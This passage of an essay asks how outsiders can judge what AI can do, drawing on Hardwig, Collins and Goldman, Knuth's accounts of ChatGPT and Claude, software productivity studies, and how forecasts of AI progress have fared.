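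Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig cites a physics paper whose 99 authors measured the production of charmed particles. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five groups in different places then analyzed the pictures to find 47 events. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was calculated. If people could know only what they had observed themselves, none of the 99 would have known the result of their own experiment.

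Chains of trust have to end with someone who has the evidence, so somebody must run the AI system, but it needn't be the critic. But Hardwig thinks that laypeople who raise objections must let the experts decide whether the objections are good, since only the experts can tell. A critic who relies on other people's tests therefore can't ignore a test just because its results seem implausible. When the experts disagree, as they often do about AI, Hardwig advises laypeople to suspend belief unless they can tell which experts are better. The philosopher Alvin Goldman has proposed several ways to do that.

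### Passing as a physicist

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans think an outsider can do more than defer to practitioners. Their paper *Expertise Revisited I* (2015) describes interactional expertise, a command of a field's language and judgments gained by talking with practitioners, without practicing. People who have it can't do the work, but they understand it well enough to make technical judgments as good as a practitioner's.

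The idea grew partly out of the debate over Dreyfus's criticism of AI. Dreyfus argued that computers could not be intelligent without bodies. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat replied by citing Madeleine, a woman almost totally disabled from birth who, according to the neurologist Oliver Sacks, spoke fluently. Collins agreed with Lenat that people can learn to talk about activities their bodies don't allow, as long as they grow up among people who do them. But he still thought computers could not be intelligent, because they could not be socialized.

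Collins is the best-known test case. He had studied gravitational-wave physicists since 1972, and from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he attended nearly all of their conferences. He could not do their calculations or help build a detector. *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes an experiment in which a physicist put seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist. Nine more physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven could not tell which was which, and two picked Collins as the real physicist.

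In 2015 he took a harder test with eight new questions, which astronomers and social scientists also answered. Markers scored each answer from 1 to 4 without knowing who wrote it, for a maximum total of 32.

| Who answered | Score from gravitational-wave physicists | Score from social scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Astronomers from the same department | 19 | 17 |
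| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

The astronomers did little better than the social scientists, although they worked down the hall from the specialists. The best of them had learned about the field from seminars, from reviewing papers and from articles at the level of *Scientific American*. Many critics and enthusiasts follow AI in much the same way. A computer scientist who knows how neural networks work but rarely talks to people who use the latest models may be in the astronomers' position. As the right-hand column shows, markers without special knowledge gave all the groups about the same score. Readers who don't know AI will probably find it just as hard to tell which of its critics know what they are talking about.

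Collins's knowledge had also started to go out of date. When asked what kinds of noise an underground detector would avoid, he gave the accepted answer of a decade earlier and was sure that the physicists were wrong. Physicists had since found that changes in air density mattered less than tiny ripples in the ground. He had gone to no more than about one meeting a year for the previous three or four years. AI changes much faster than gravitational-wave physics, so a critic who lost touch with users for a few months could probably make the same kind of mistake.

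These tests involved one exceptional person and a handful of markers. Collins had also spent years visiting laboratories, so he may not have learned everything by talking. Collins and Evans call the strongest version of their theory a "bold conjecture" that may be wrong. Still, the results are good evidence that someone can understand a technical field without practicing it. They don't show that a critic can understand AI just by reading about it, since Collins had spent decades talking with people in the field.

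### What use adds

Conversation can't teach everything. Collins could discuss detectors but not build one, and someone who has read a lot about elicitation may still not know what to change when a model gets stuck. Critics can learn what a system can do without this skill, by looking at what skilled people got out of it, but they may need some of it to interpret failures. An experienced user who reads a transcript of a failed trial may notice that the request was ambiguous or that the model couldn't open the file, while a newcomer sees only a stupid answer.

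Using a system also gives people a sense of where and how often it fails. People tend to publish spectacular successes and funny mistakes, but few post about an agent that stopped halfway through a dull task or forgot an instruction after an hour. Regular users see all of these in their own work, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. Someone who reads only what others choose to publish doesn't, but can most easily learn some of this by asking several regular users what went wrong last week.

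Users also learn sooner what a new model can do, because they can test it on their own question the day it comes out, while non-users must wait for someone else to try something similar and report the result.

### Donald Knuth's twenty questions

Donald Knuth, the Stanford computer scientist who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, has twice published a detailed judgment of an AI system that someone else was operating. In April 2023, he wrote 20 questions without any idea what the answers might be and asked a graduate student to put them to ChatGPT. He published every answer in full with his comments (Knuth, 2023).

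ChatGPT's prose impressed Knuth, who thought it far better than 99% of what people write and said it was definitely not the work of a program that just picks the most predictable continuation. Its facts were much worse. When asked how many chapters Leon Uris's novel *The Haj* has, it confidently described three parts with 51 chapters and an epilogue, but the book has 77 chapters, a prelude and no epilogue. It also did not account for the stock market being closed on Saturdays. When Knuth asked for a sentence made up only of five-letter words, five of the eight words in the answer had five letters, which he considered better than most people could do.

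One question came from Knuth's father, who in 1968 had asked ELIZA where and when the sun would be directly overhead in Japan. ELIZA answered, "Why do you ask?" ChatGPT named Kagoshima and gave a time. Knuth said he didn't remember enough physics to check this, but a correspondent told him it was wrong, because Kagoshima is too far north for the sun ever to be directly overhead.

Heavy users could object that Knuth saw only one attempt at each question, from the weaker model. He knew this, because the student had told him that GPT-4 did even better. But he was judging the answers he had been given, and he didn't claim that AI could never do better. He also discovered jaggedness from that single set of answers, without using the system himself. His lack of interest was a bigger limitation. He ended by saying that the topic was "emphatically not for me" and that he would leave such research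 to others.

In May Knuth asked Stephen Wolfram, who created the Wolfram programming language, how to write a function that converts hexadecimal numbers. Wolfram replied with a method and later put Knuth's question to GPT-4, word for word. Knuth thought GPT-4 gave the best possible answer. It had even identified which programming language he meant. He added the condition "Assuming that Stephen wasn't playing games with me", and everyone who relies on another person's trial has to make the same assumption.

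### An open problem

Almost three years later, Knuth opened *Claude's Cycles* (2026) with "Shock! Shock!" Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks. The problem concerns m³ points, each with three coordinates i, j and k that run from 0 to m − 1. Each point has three possible moves, which add 1 to i, j or k, with m − 1 wrapping around to 0. The task is to find a method, for every m greater than 2, of dividing all the moves into three round trips that each visit every point exactly once.

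Knuth had solved the case m = 3. His friend Filip Stappers had found solutions for every m from 4 to 16, but no general rule. Stappers then gave Claude the problem in Knuth's words and told it to write down its progress after every program it ran. Claude tried simple formulas, exhaustive search and random search. After 25 explorations it concluded that searching could find individual solutions but not a general construction. The 31st exploration, about an hour after the start, produced a program that worked for the odd values Claude tried. Stappers tested the program on every odd m from 3 to 101 and told Knuth.

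The rule for the first trip depends on s, the remainder when i + j + k is divided by m:

- If s = 0, add 1 to i when j = m − 1, and otherwise to k.
- If s is between 0 and m − 1, add 1 to k when i = m − 1, and otherwise to j.
- If s = m − 1, add 1 to k when i = 0, and otherwise to j.

Knuth proved that this works. Each move raises s by 1, so the trip returns to s = 0 every m moves. While i is 0, k goes up by 2 between returns. Because m is odd, steps of 2 reach all m values of k before repeating any. The trip therefore makes m rounds of m moves and visits all m² points with i = 0 before i changes. Similar arguments cover the other values of i and the other two trips. If m is even, steps of 2 miss half the values, so the rule fails.

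He also showed that exactly 760 solutions of this general kind work for all odd m, and Claude had found one of them. Within days, Kim Morrison translated his proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

Stappers also told Knuth about problems with Claude. It stopped on random errors, and he had to restart it and lost some of its results. He had to keep reminding it to record its progress. When he asked it to go on to even values of m, it got stuck and eventually couldn't write and run its test programs properly. Others soon made progress with OpenAI's models. Ho Boon Suan got GPT-5.3-codex to produce a program for even values from 8 up, and GPT-5.4 Pro then wrote a 14-page proof, which he said he had not needed to edit.

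### What changed Knuth's mind

Knuth wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days". Other people had operated the systems in both of his accounts, so his own use doesn't explain the change. The models had improved enormously over three years, but that didn't change his mind until he saw new evidence.

In 2023 he already knew or could look up the answers to most of his questions, so a correct answer might have shown only that ChatGPT had learned the facts. In 2026 nobody he knew of had solved the problem, and he knew how hard it was because he had tried and failed to solve it himself. A colleague later found a relevant paper that he had missed, but it did not contain the solution. He could also check the result without trusting Claude, Anthropic or Stappers, because he proved that the construction was correct.

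Knuth did have to trust Stappers about where the construction came from. If Stappers had found the rule himself and given it to Claude, the mathematics would have looked the same. The record of Claude's explorations makes this unlikely, and the coaching Knuth describes for the odd case was about keeping notes, not mathematics. Hardwig's account fits Knuth's trust well, because Knuth had good reasons to believe that Stappers had good reasons to say Claude had found the construction.

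The episode is a counterexample to the claim that people can learn what AI can do only by using it. It also counts against the weaker claim that using it is always the best way to learn. Someone who chatted with Claude every day but couldn't follow the proof would have learned less from this result than Knuth did.

But Knuth found out late, and only because Stappers had what Knuth called the "gumption" to ask Claude. By then Aaronson had already published his account of GPT-5 contributing a key step to a proof. If Knuth had regularly tried his problems on new models, he might have changed his mind sooner and saved himself some work. He doesn't say which opinions he had to revise, so nobody can tell exactly how wrong he had been.

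### Proofs, transcripts, benchmarks and trials

Most people have to rely on published evidence because they don't have a friend who tries new models on open problems. Different kinds of evidence are useful for judging different claims.

A machine-checked proof is the best public evidence of a capability, because it makes no difference who publishes it or why. But the check shows only that the proof establishes the formal statement. It doesn't show whether the statement means what people think it means, though an expert can usually tell by reading it. It also doesn't show who had the idea, how many attempts failed or what they cost. In Knuth's case, Morrison's Lean check confirmed a human proof about a construction that Claude had found, so it shows that Claude's answer was right, but not that Claude could prove it. A greater limitation is that formal proofs can't demonstrate some capabilities,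 such as writing a persuasive legal brief.

Published transcripts cover almost any task, but the person who posts one may have tried 50 times and kept the strangest result. Knuth's 2023 experiment is a good example of how to avoid this, because he fixed the questions beforehand and published all the answers. With only one answer to each question, though, readers can learn little about how often ChatGPT would have got it right. Other people can at least repeat a test if the transcript gives the exact prompt and model and the company still offers that model.

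Benchmarks measure how often systems succeed, on far more tasks than most individuals would try. However, their questions can leak into the training data, and developers can tune models to the test. Tasks with neat, gradable answers may also be a poor guide to messy work. Unsolved problems reduce the worry about leaks, because nobody can have published the solutions. Adamczewski and Bloom's Erdős problems had this advantage, and the models' low scores on them show that benchmarks don't always make models look good. The worry about messy work is harder to address, and a high score in mathematics doesn't give a non-user evidence that a model can run an office.

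Randomized trials such as METR's are better evidence of usefulness, but they are slow and small, and their results soon go out of date, so a critic who cites one has to say which models it tested.

### What software output shows

If AI makes programmers much more productive, there should eventually be more software. People who don't use AI can look for this increase in studies, since no single user could observe it anyway. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined records of AI use with the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They used a matched event study, which compares how people's work changes after they take up a tool with how it changes for similar people who haven't. The cumulative increase in commits, the batches of changes that programmers save, was 40% with autocomplete, 140% with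 agents that programmers supervise as they go, and 180% with agents that work by themselves.

Much less of this reached the public. MIT Sloan reports that the number of projects rose by 50% and releases by 30%. Across four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total app use.

They explain the gap by human bottlenecks. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that extra AI is a poor replacement for missing human work. A standard formula shows what this implies. If C is the amount of code and H the amount of other human work, both set to 1 before AI, and they matter equally, then output is

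Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

The equal weights are made up, but the exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity. If code rises by 180% (C = 2.8) and H stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited code would raise output by at most 26%. The formula Kwa applied to Anthropic assumes an elasticity of 1, which would give a gain of 67% here. How much AI speeds up a whole organization therefore depends heavily on how easily it can replace the remaining human work.

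*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found such a bottleneck at one company. It followed 802 developers whose employer had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. But the share that got at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Changes written by AI took about 22% longer from start to finish than the same developer's other changes of similar size in the same month. They drew more comments from reviewers but no more rounds of revision. Human reviewers did not get faster, so the company kept up by letting more changes skip human review.

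Neither study assigned AI at random. Developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, and matching can't fully correct for that. Employees under orders to double their pull requests can split one change into two. Commits are easy to inflate the same way, but releases are harder, and the low rate of reversals suggests that the company's extra changes were not mostly junk. Both studies also recorded what people did instead of asking them.

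These figures are easy to misuse in a dispute about capabilities, because enthusiasts can quote the 180% and critics the 30%, even though both come from the same developers. The 30% doesn't show that the agents write bad code, since people could be delaying the releases. Figures on adoption have a similar limitation. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognize AI-written code in over 30 million commits and estimated that AI was writing 29% of Python functions in the United States. This is good evidence that programmers find AI useful enough to keep its code, but it doesn't show how difficult the functions were or whether using AI saved time.

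### The complaint that company releases are advertising

Much of the evidence about new models comes from the companies that sell them, and critics often dismiss it as advertising, with some justification. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Mythos turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 72% of the time, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 4.6. The test used a copy of the browser without some of its defenses, and nearly all the successes relied on two bugs that the browser no longer has. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, Mythos fully succeeded only 4.4% of the time.

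Anthropic had also measured and reported the lower figure. Someone who dismissed the whole report as advertising would have missed both the best evidence against its headline number and the evidence that Mythos could exploit those two bugs far more reliably than the earlier model.

Hardwig allows laypeople to discount an expert who has an interest in the outcome. He adds that bias matters much less among peers, because they can test each other's arguments instead of taking them on trust. Bias in company releases also matters much less when outsiders can test the claims. Anyone could check the proofs that OpenAI published in October, for example, and the company has since withdrawn or repaired some of them. Outsiders can check much less in a staff survey about productivity, or in evidence that a company has redacted, so they have good reason to discount such evidence heavily. But a biased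 source's claim can still be true, so a critic who says that a model can't do something needs evidence of failure as well as a reason to distrust the company.

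## Who counts as an expert, and how expert forecasts have fared

Most people can't test a company's claims about a new model, so they have to decide whom to believe. An AI company's chief scientist, a linguist and a programmer who has worked with agents for two years may all speak as experts and contradict each other. Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* how a layperson can choose between such rivals without first becoming an expert.

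Goldman defines an expert, regardless of reputation, as someone who has many more true beliefs about a subject than most people do and the skill to answer new questions about it. He also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the evidence and what leading researchers make of it, even if their own conclusions are mostly wrong. Many people on both sides of the AI dispute are experts in the weaker sense, but they disagree about who is an expert in the stronger sense.

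### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman suggests that a layperson judge rival experts by their arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, how other experts rate them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

Laypeople usually can't check the technical premises of an argument, but they can notice when one side keeps answering objections and the other doesn't. METR, for example, had an answer for anyone who objected that its developers were new to Cursor. Goldman is cautious about this sort of evidence, because a practiced debater can reply quickly and smoothly without knowing more than the opponent. But arguments about AI are easier for outsiders to judge than most, because anyone can see whether a program runs.

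Degrees, jobs and prizes are ratings by other experts. They show that a person mastered what a field considered basic at the time, which may have little to do with this year's models. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, said in a 2018 lecture that language systems work much better when people put no linguistic knowledge into them. An excerpt from a book by Robert Wright (Fortune, 2026) contrasts this with the earlier expectation that someone would have to build the connection between words and meanings into the machine. Hinton was right about language systems, and his prizes are good evidence that he understands neural networks. They are not evidence that he understands hospitals, and he wrongly predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

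Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs to show how interests can matter. It found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may mainly fund studies of drugs they already expect to work. But a reader who knew only that a drug company had sponsored a study would still have good reason to trust a favorable report less, and the same applies to a company's report on its own AI model. Goldman thinks outsiders have more trouble detecting a bias that a whole field shares, because the colleagues who vouch for an expert share it too. AI researchers may have such a bias, since those of every opinion gain money and attention when their subject seems important.

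Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. In 2001 most people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to check by looking up. Someone who repeatedly gets such questions right in advance must know something that other people don't. This test suits AI because many forecasts about it can be checked within a year or two.

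Some philosophers object that applying these tests properly takes expertise that laypeople lack. Someone has to decide, for instance, whether a proof counts as "original mathematics". The objection is weaker when forecasters agree on a scoring rule in advance, as they do in the tournaments described below.

### When agreement adds little

It seems natural to side with the larger number of experts, but Goldman shows that this can be a mistake. Suppose a layperson learns that expert X believes a claim H. The layperson should multiply the odds of H by the likelihood ratio

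P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false).

On learning that Y believes H as well, the layperson should multiply the odds again by

P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is false).

If Y believes whatever X believes, both probabilities in the second ratio are 1, so Y's agreement adds no evidence. It also adds none if Y copies X only 80% of the time, as long as Y is equally likely to copy X's mistakes and X's correct beliefs. Y's agreement is evidence only to the extent that Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

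Agreement among experts can be much stronger evidence when they reach their beliefs independently. Suppose each expert would believe a claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false. One expert's belief then doubles the odds that the claim is true. Five experts who reach that belief independently multiply the odds by 32, but if four of them simply adopted the fifth's belief, the five together only double the odds.

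Much of the agreement about AI is of the second sort. People who shared Shumer's essay added no evidence, and neither did the critics who repeated that 95% of corporate AI pilots had failed. Someone who reruns a test or looks for objections that the original author overlooked adds more. But people can also make the same mistake without copying each other, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did when they misjudged their speed. By Goldman's reasoning, three people who timed their work with and without AI could count for more than a hundred who judged their speed by feel.

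### What each group can see

Six groups regularly speak as experts on AI capabilities.

| Group | What they see | What they tend to miss | What they stand to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model builders | Unreleased models, internal tests, training methods | How ordinary customers get on with the product | Sales, shares, the success of their own work |
| Independent evaluators | Many models under the same conditions, with the failures counted | Work that is hard to score | Access to companies, attention for striking results |
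| Heavy users | Everyday successes and failures on real work | How the work would have gone without AI | Reputations and habits built on the tools |
| Specialists in the task | Whether an answer is correct, new or useful | What a better model or harness could do | Their jobs and standing |
| Cognitive scientists and linguists | Odd failures that suggest a lack of understanding | Success by methods unlike human ones | Theories that AI might undermine |
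| Forecasters | Past trends and past mistakes | Breaks in a trend | Demand for their forecasts |

Many people belong to more than one group. Aaronson was both a user and a specialist when he tried GPT-5 on his quantum problem, so he could tell that its first answer was wrong.

Specialists are the best judges of an answer once they can read it, but they may be no better than others at predicting when AI will produce it. The Forecasting Research Institute consulted 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters for a 2025 study. Most of the experts thought AI would not cross one critical threshold until 2030, but it had already done so in early 2025.

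Cognitive scientists look for failures that a busy user might never notice. In Princeton CITP's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a conversation between the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and the cognitive scientist Melanie Mitchell, one of them describes playing rock-paper-scissors with every new chatbot. The chatbot types its choice first, so the human wins every time. When asked why, the chatbot answers that the human must be good at reading robot minds. A programmer could work with the same model for months without learning that it can miss something so obvious. But the game shows little about how well the model writes code, and the result holds only for the chatbots that someone has tried it on.

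Some forecasters now compete with AI, which gives them a stake in how its abilities are judged. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey that asked when AI would beat superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, on its benchmark. Good Judgment, the company that recruits superforecasters, objected to the institute's summary of their answers. Its response, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, argues that "bullish" was the wrong word and that the best forecasts will come from superforecasters working with AI. Good Judgment may well have been right about what its forecasters had said, but it also had a commercial interest in defending them. By November, AI forecasters equaled or beat the top humans on traditional questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026).

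### Evidence that only insiders have

AI companies test new models before releasing them and keep some for internal use. A critic who carefully tests the best public model, or someone who uses it heavily, can therefore be right about that model and still have an outdated view of what AI can do. The people with the newest evidence work for the companies, which also have the most to gain from favorable reports.

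Independent evaluators can help only if a company gives them access. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that METR spent 11 weeks studying how AI affected Anthropic's research. METR estimated that the models' combined score on a set of tests rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. It also concluded that faster growth in computing power for training could not explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the evidence.

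Outsiders therefore can't judge that part of METR's argument and have to consider METR's interests and record instead. METR has less reason than Anthropic to exaggerate, and in 2025 it published a result that embarrassed AI enthusiasts. But it needs companies' permission to do such work again. It also estimated that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration but called this a guess, which people can easily leave out when they repeat the figure.

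Insiders expect more of AI than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with American adults and found that 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. The staff may know more, but people who expect a lot from AI are also more likely to take a job at Anthropic, and those who work there have reasons to believe in its product. A survey of expectations can't separate these explanations, so forecasts that can already be checked against outcomes are more useful.

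### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method of the best-known survey of AI researchers, which the same lead author ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023, the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. A year earlier, the date had been 2060.

When asked about jobs, the researchers gave a much later date, with a 50% chance of full automation of all occupations by 2116. Machines that can do every task better than people should be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats such framing effects as a serious weakness of expert surveys. It also warns that optimists about AI may be overrepresented, although in 2023 most groups of researchers responded at similar rates.

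Even if optimists were overrepresented, the experts were not optimistic enough about mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences estimated when AI would solve an important unsolved problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. They knew how AI systems worked, and many of them built such systems for a living. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by its AI agents, that solves the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about fluid flow. A researcher who gave 2054 as the even-odds date could still have allowed some chance of an early success, but 28 years is a very large error.

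### Superforecasters and specialists

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines a superforecaster as someone who either finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, or did very well in a public tournament on geopolitical questions. If accuracy were a general skill, superforecasters should do well at forecasting AI too.

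From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people, some superforecasters and others specialists in the relevant subjects, made forecasts about risks to humanity and tried to persuade each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall.

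The specialists predicted AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters. Participants had predicted how well the best models would do by June 2025 on three benchmarks of competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts. The specialists had assigned probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the results that occurred, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that the superforecasters had underestimated progress even more. According to Longterm Wiki, the average probability assigned to AI outcomes that occurred was 24.6% for the specialists and 9.7% for the superforecasters.

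Both the superforecasters and the specialists expected slower progress than occurred, but the specialists assigned about two and a half times as much probability to the actual outcomes. However, the sample was only a few questions about AI, and the answers were not independent, since one unexpected advance in language models could raise all three scores at once. The result is decent evidence that superforecasters' skill with geopolitics didn't carry over to AI in those years, though only weak evidence about how the two groups would compare if progress stalled.

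The institute's later project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys the same sorts of people repeatedly over three years. Its experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff from the leading companies. The median expert expected AI to matter about as much by 2040 as a "technology of the century".

Even the professional forecasters at the Forecasting Research Institute misreported one of their LEAP questions, as a writer known as titotal noticed. The question asked people to predict what others would later judge to have happened, not what would happen. According to comments on the institute's post *Introducing LEAP*, the institute then corrected both the post and its report. An outsider could find the mistake because the institute had published enough information, which companies don't do in their redacted reports.

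### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

Benjamin Todd, who writes about careers and advanced AI and sits on the LEAP panel, compared forecasts from 2025 with what had happened by October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
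|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
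| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict it, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd gives two main reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low benchmark scores. Early on, a score can take about as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%. If a model scores 2% and the score doubles every six months, it will reach 32% in two years. Someone who sees the score rise from 2% to 4% and expects two more points every six months will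 predict 10%.

His scoring is informal. He chose which forecasts to discuss, several of them his own, and he had publicly argued that very advanced AI might arrive by 2030. The period also favored people who always expect fast progress. Herbert Simon, whose chess forecast was off by thirty years, would have scored well in 2026 with the same optimism. But the benchmark scores are public, and the gaps are too large to be explained by his choice of questions within mathematics or programming.

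Todd judges company leaders' forecasts more favorably than some of the evidence supports. He says people would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders predicted within six months would take six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of the most prominent public predictions, of which five had come due by September. Only one had come true, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses were Hinton's prediction about radiologists and three predictions for 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code, and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce.

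Five predictions are far too few to rank anybody, and the ledger is limited to bold ones by design. It also grades each as a hit or a miss, so a forecast that comes true six months late counts the same as one that never does. That grading could explain why the ledger differs from Todd's verdict, but his rule is less favorable to the leaders than it sounds. A wait of 18 months instead of six is three times as long, which matters to an employer who has stopped hiring in the meantime. For someone who wants to know what AI will be able to do within a few years, the leaders were still a better guide than the researchers who answered 2054.

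### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. Its members regularly grade and revise their forecasts, which makes their mistakes unusually easy to track.

The AI 2027 scenario at first seemed too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Their forecasts then began to move earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this as AI so good at programming that a leading company would sooner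 lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed and that they were somewhat more confident in them because their methods had improved.

Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic contradicted those forecasts. If progress was running at 1.9 times its old pace and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say that even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. They now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest,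 had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

Lifland and colleagues reached the new dates by several methods, most of which point to some time between early 2027 and mid-2028. One method extends the recent pace of progress, another uses AI workers' estimates of how much AI helps them, and another extends a graph Anthropic published showing how much of its research it had automated. These methods are only partly independent, because much of the evidence comes from one company. Some of the evidence is also self-reported, and METR's 2025 trial gave reason to distrust such reports. The group published five days after METR did, warned that its modeling might contain errors, and reached no firm conclusion about why its earlier model had failed.

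The AI Futures Project also has a cause to promote. It argues that companies should pause or slow the most advanced work, and forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon make that case more urgent. In its favor, it published the 4% figure, and it had reported in February that progress was slower than its scenario predicted. Its frequent revisions show that it responds to evidence, but also that its confidence in August was misplaced, so its forecast could need another large revision, in either direction, before the end of 2027.

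### Capability and economic effect

Nearly everyone expected AI to take longer to do advanced mathematics than it did, but the forecasters who underestimated AI progress were much more accurate about the economy. Todd says that most of them expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026, and that none had appeared.

Hinton's mistake about radiologists shows why a forecast can be right about tasks and wrong about occupations. A model that reads scans well doesn't make radiologists obsolete, because they also talk to other doctors and take responsibility for diagnoses. The surveyed researchers may have been thinking of this when they gave such different dates for tasks and occupations, but it can't explain a 69-year gap if "every task" includes everything a job involves.

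Revenue falls somewhere in between. It shows what customers will pay, which depends on capability, but a company can pay for a tool that doesn't make it more productive. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd was too cautious about mathematics, but forecast revenue of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year and thinks that may prove too high.

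A good record on one kind of question is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on the other. Correctly doubting that AI would transform GDP by 2026 gives an economist little authority on whether it can prove theorems. The same applies to a mathematician who predicted the proofs and now forecasts unemployment.

### Whether using AI improves forecasts

The heavy users' argument suggests that people who use AI more should predict its progress better. The comparisons above don't test this, because they sort forecasters by occupation or forecasting record, not by how much they had used AI.

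The specialists' better scores in the 2022 tournament are weak evidence that first-hand use improves forecasts. The tournament ended that October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so everyday use of chatbots can't explain much of the specialists' lead. They more likely knew the research better. The errors Todd reports making also have little to do with use. He misjudged how fast scores were rising, and an afternoon with a chatbot shows only how good it is that day. Someone who tries the same hard problems on each new model may get a sense of the pace of progress, as Aaronson did when he compared GPT-5 with the models of a year before, but a published series of benchmark scores would show it too.

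A proper test of whether first-hand use improves forecasts would recruit forecasters with similar backgrounds, randomly assign half of them to work with a frontier model for a month, and score everyone's predictions a year later. The answers that Sacher and colleagues collected about 2030 will eventually allow a cruder comparison. But even if Anthropic's staff turn out to be right, it won't be clear whether they learned more from using Claude or from seeing models that nobody outside the company had tried.

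## Why people who use the same systems still disagree

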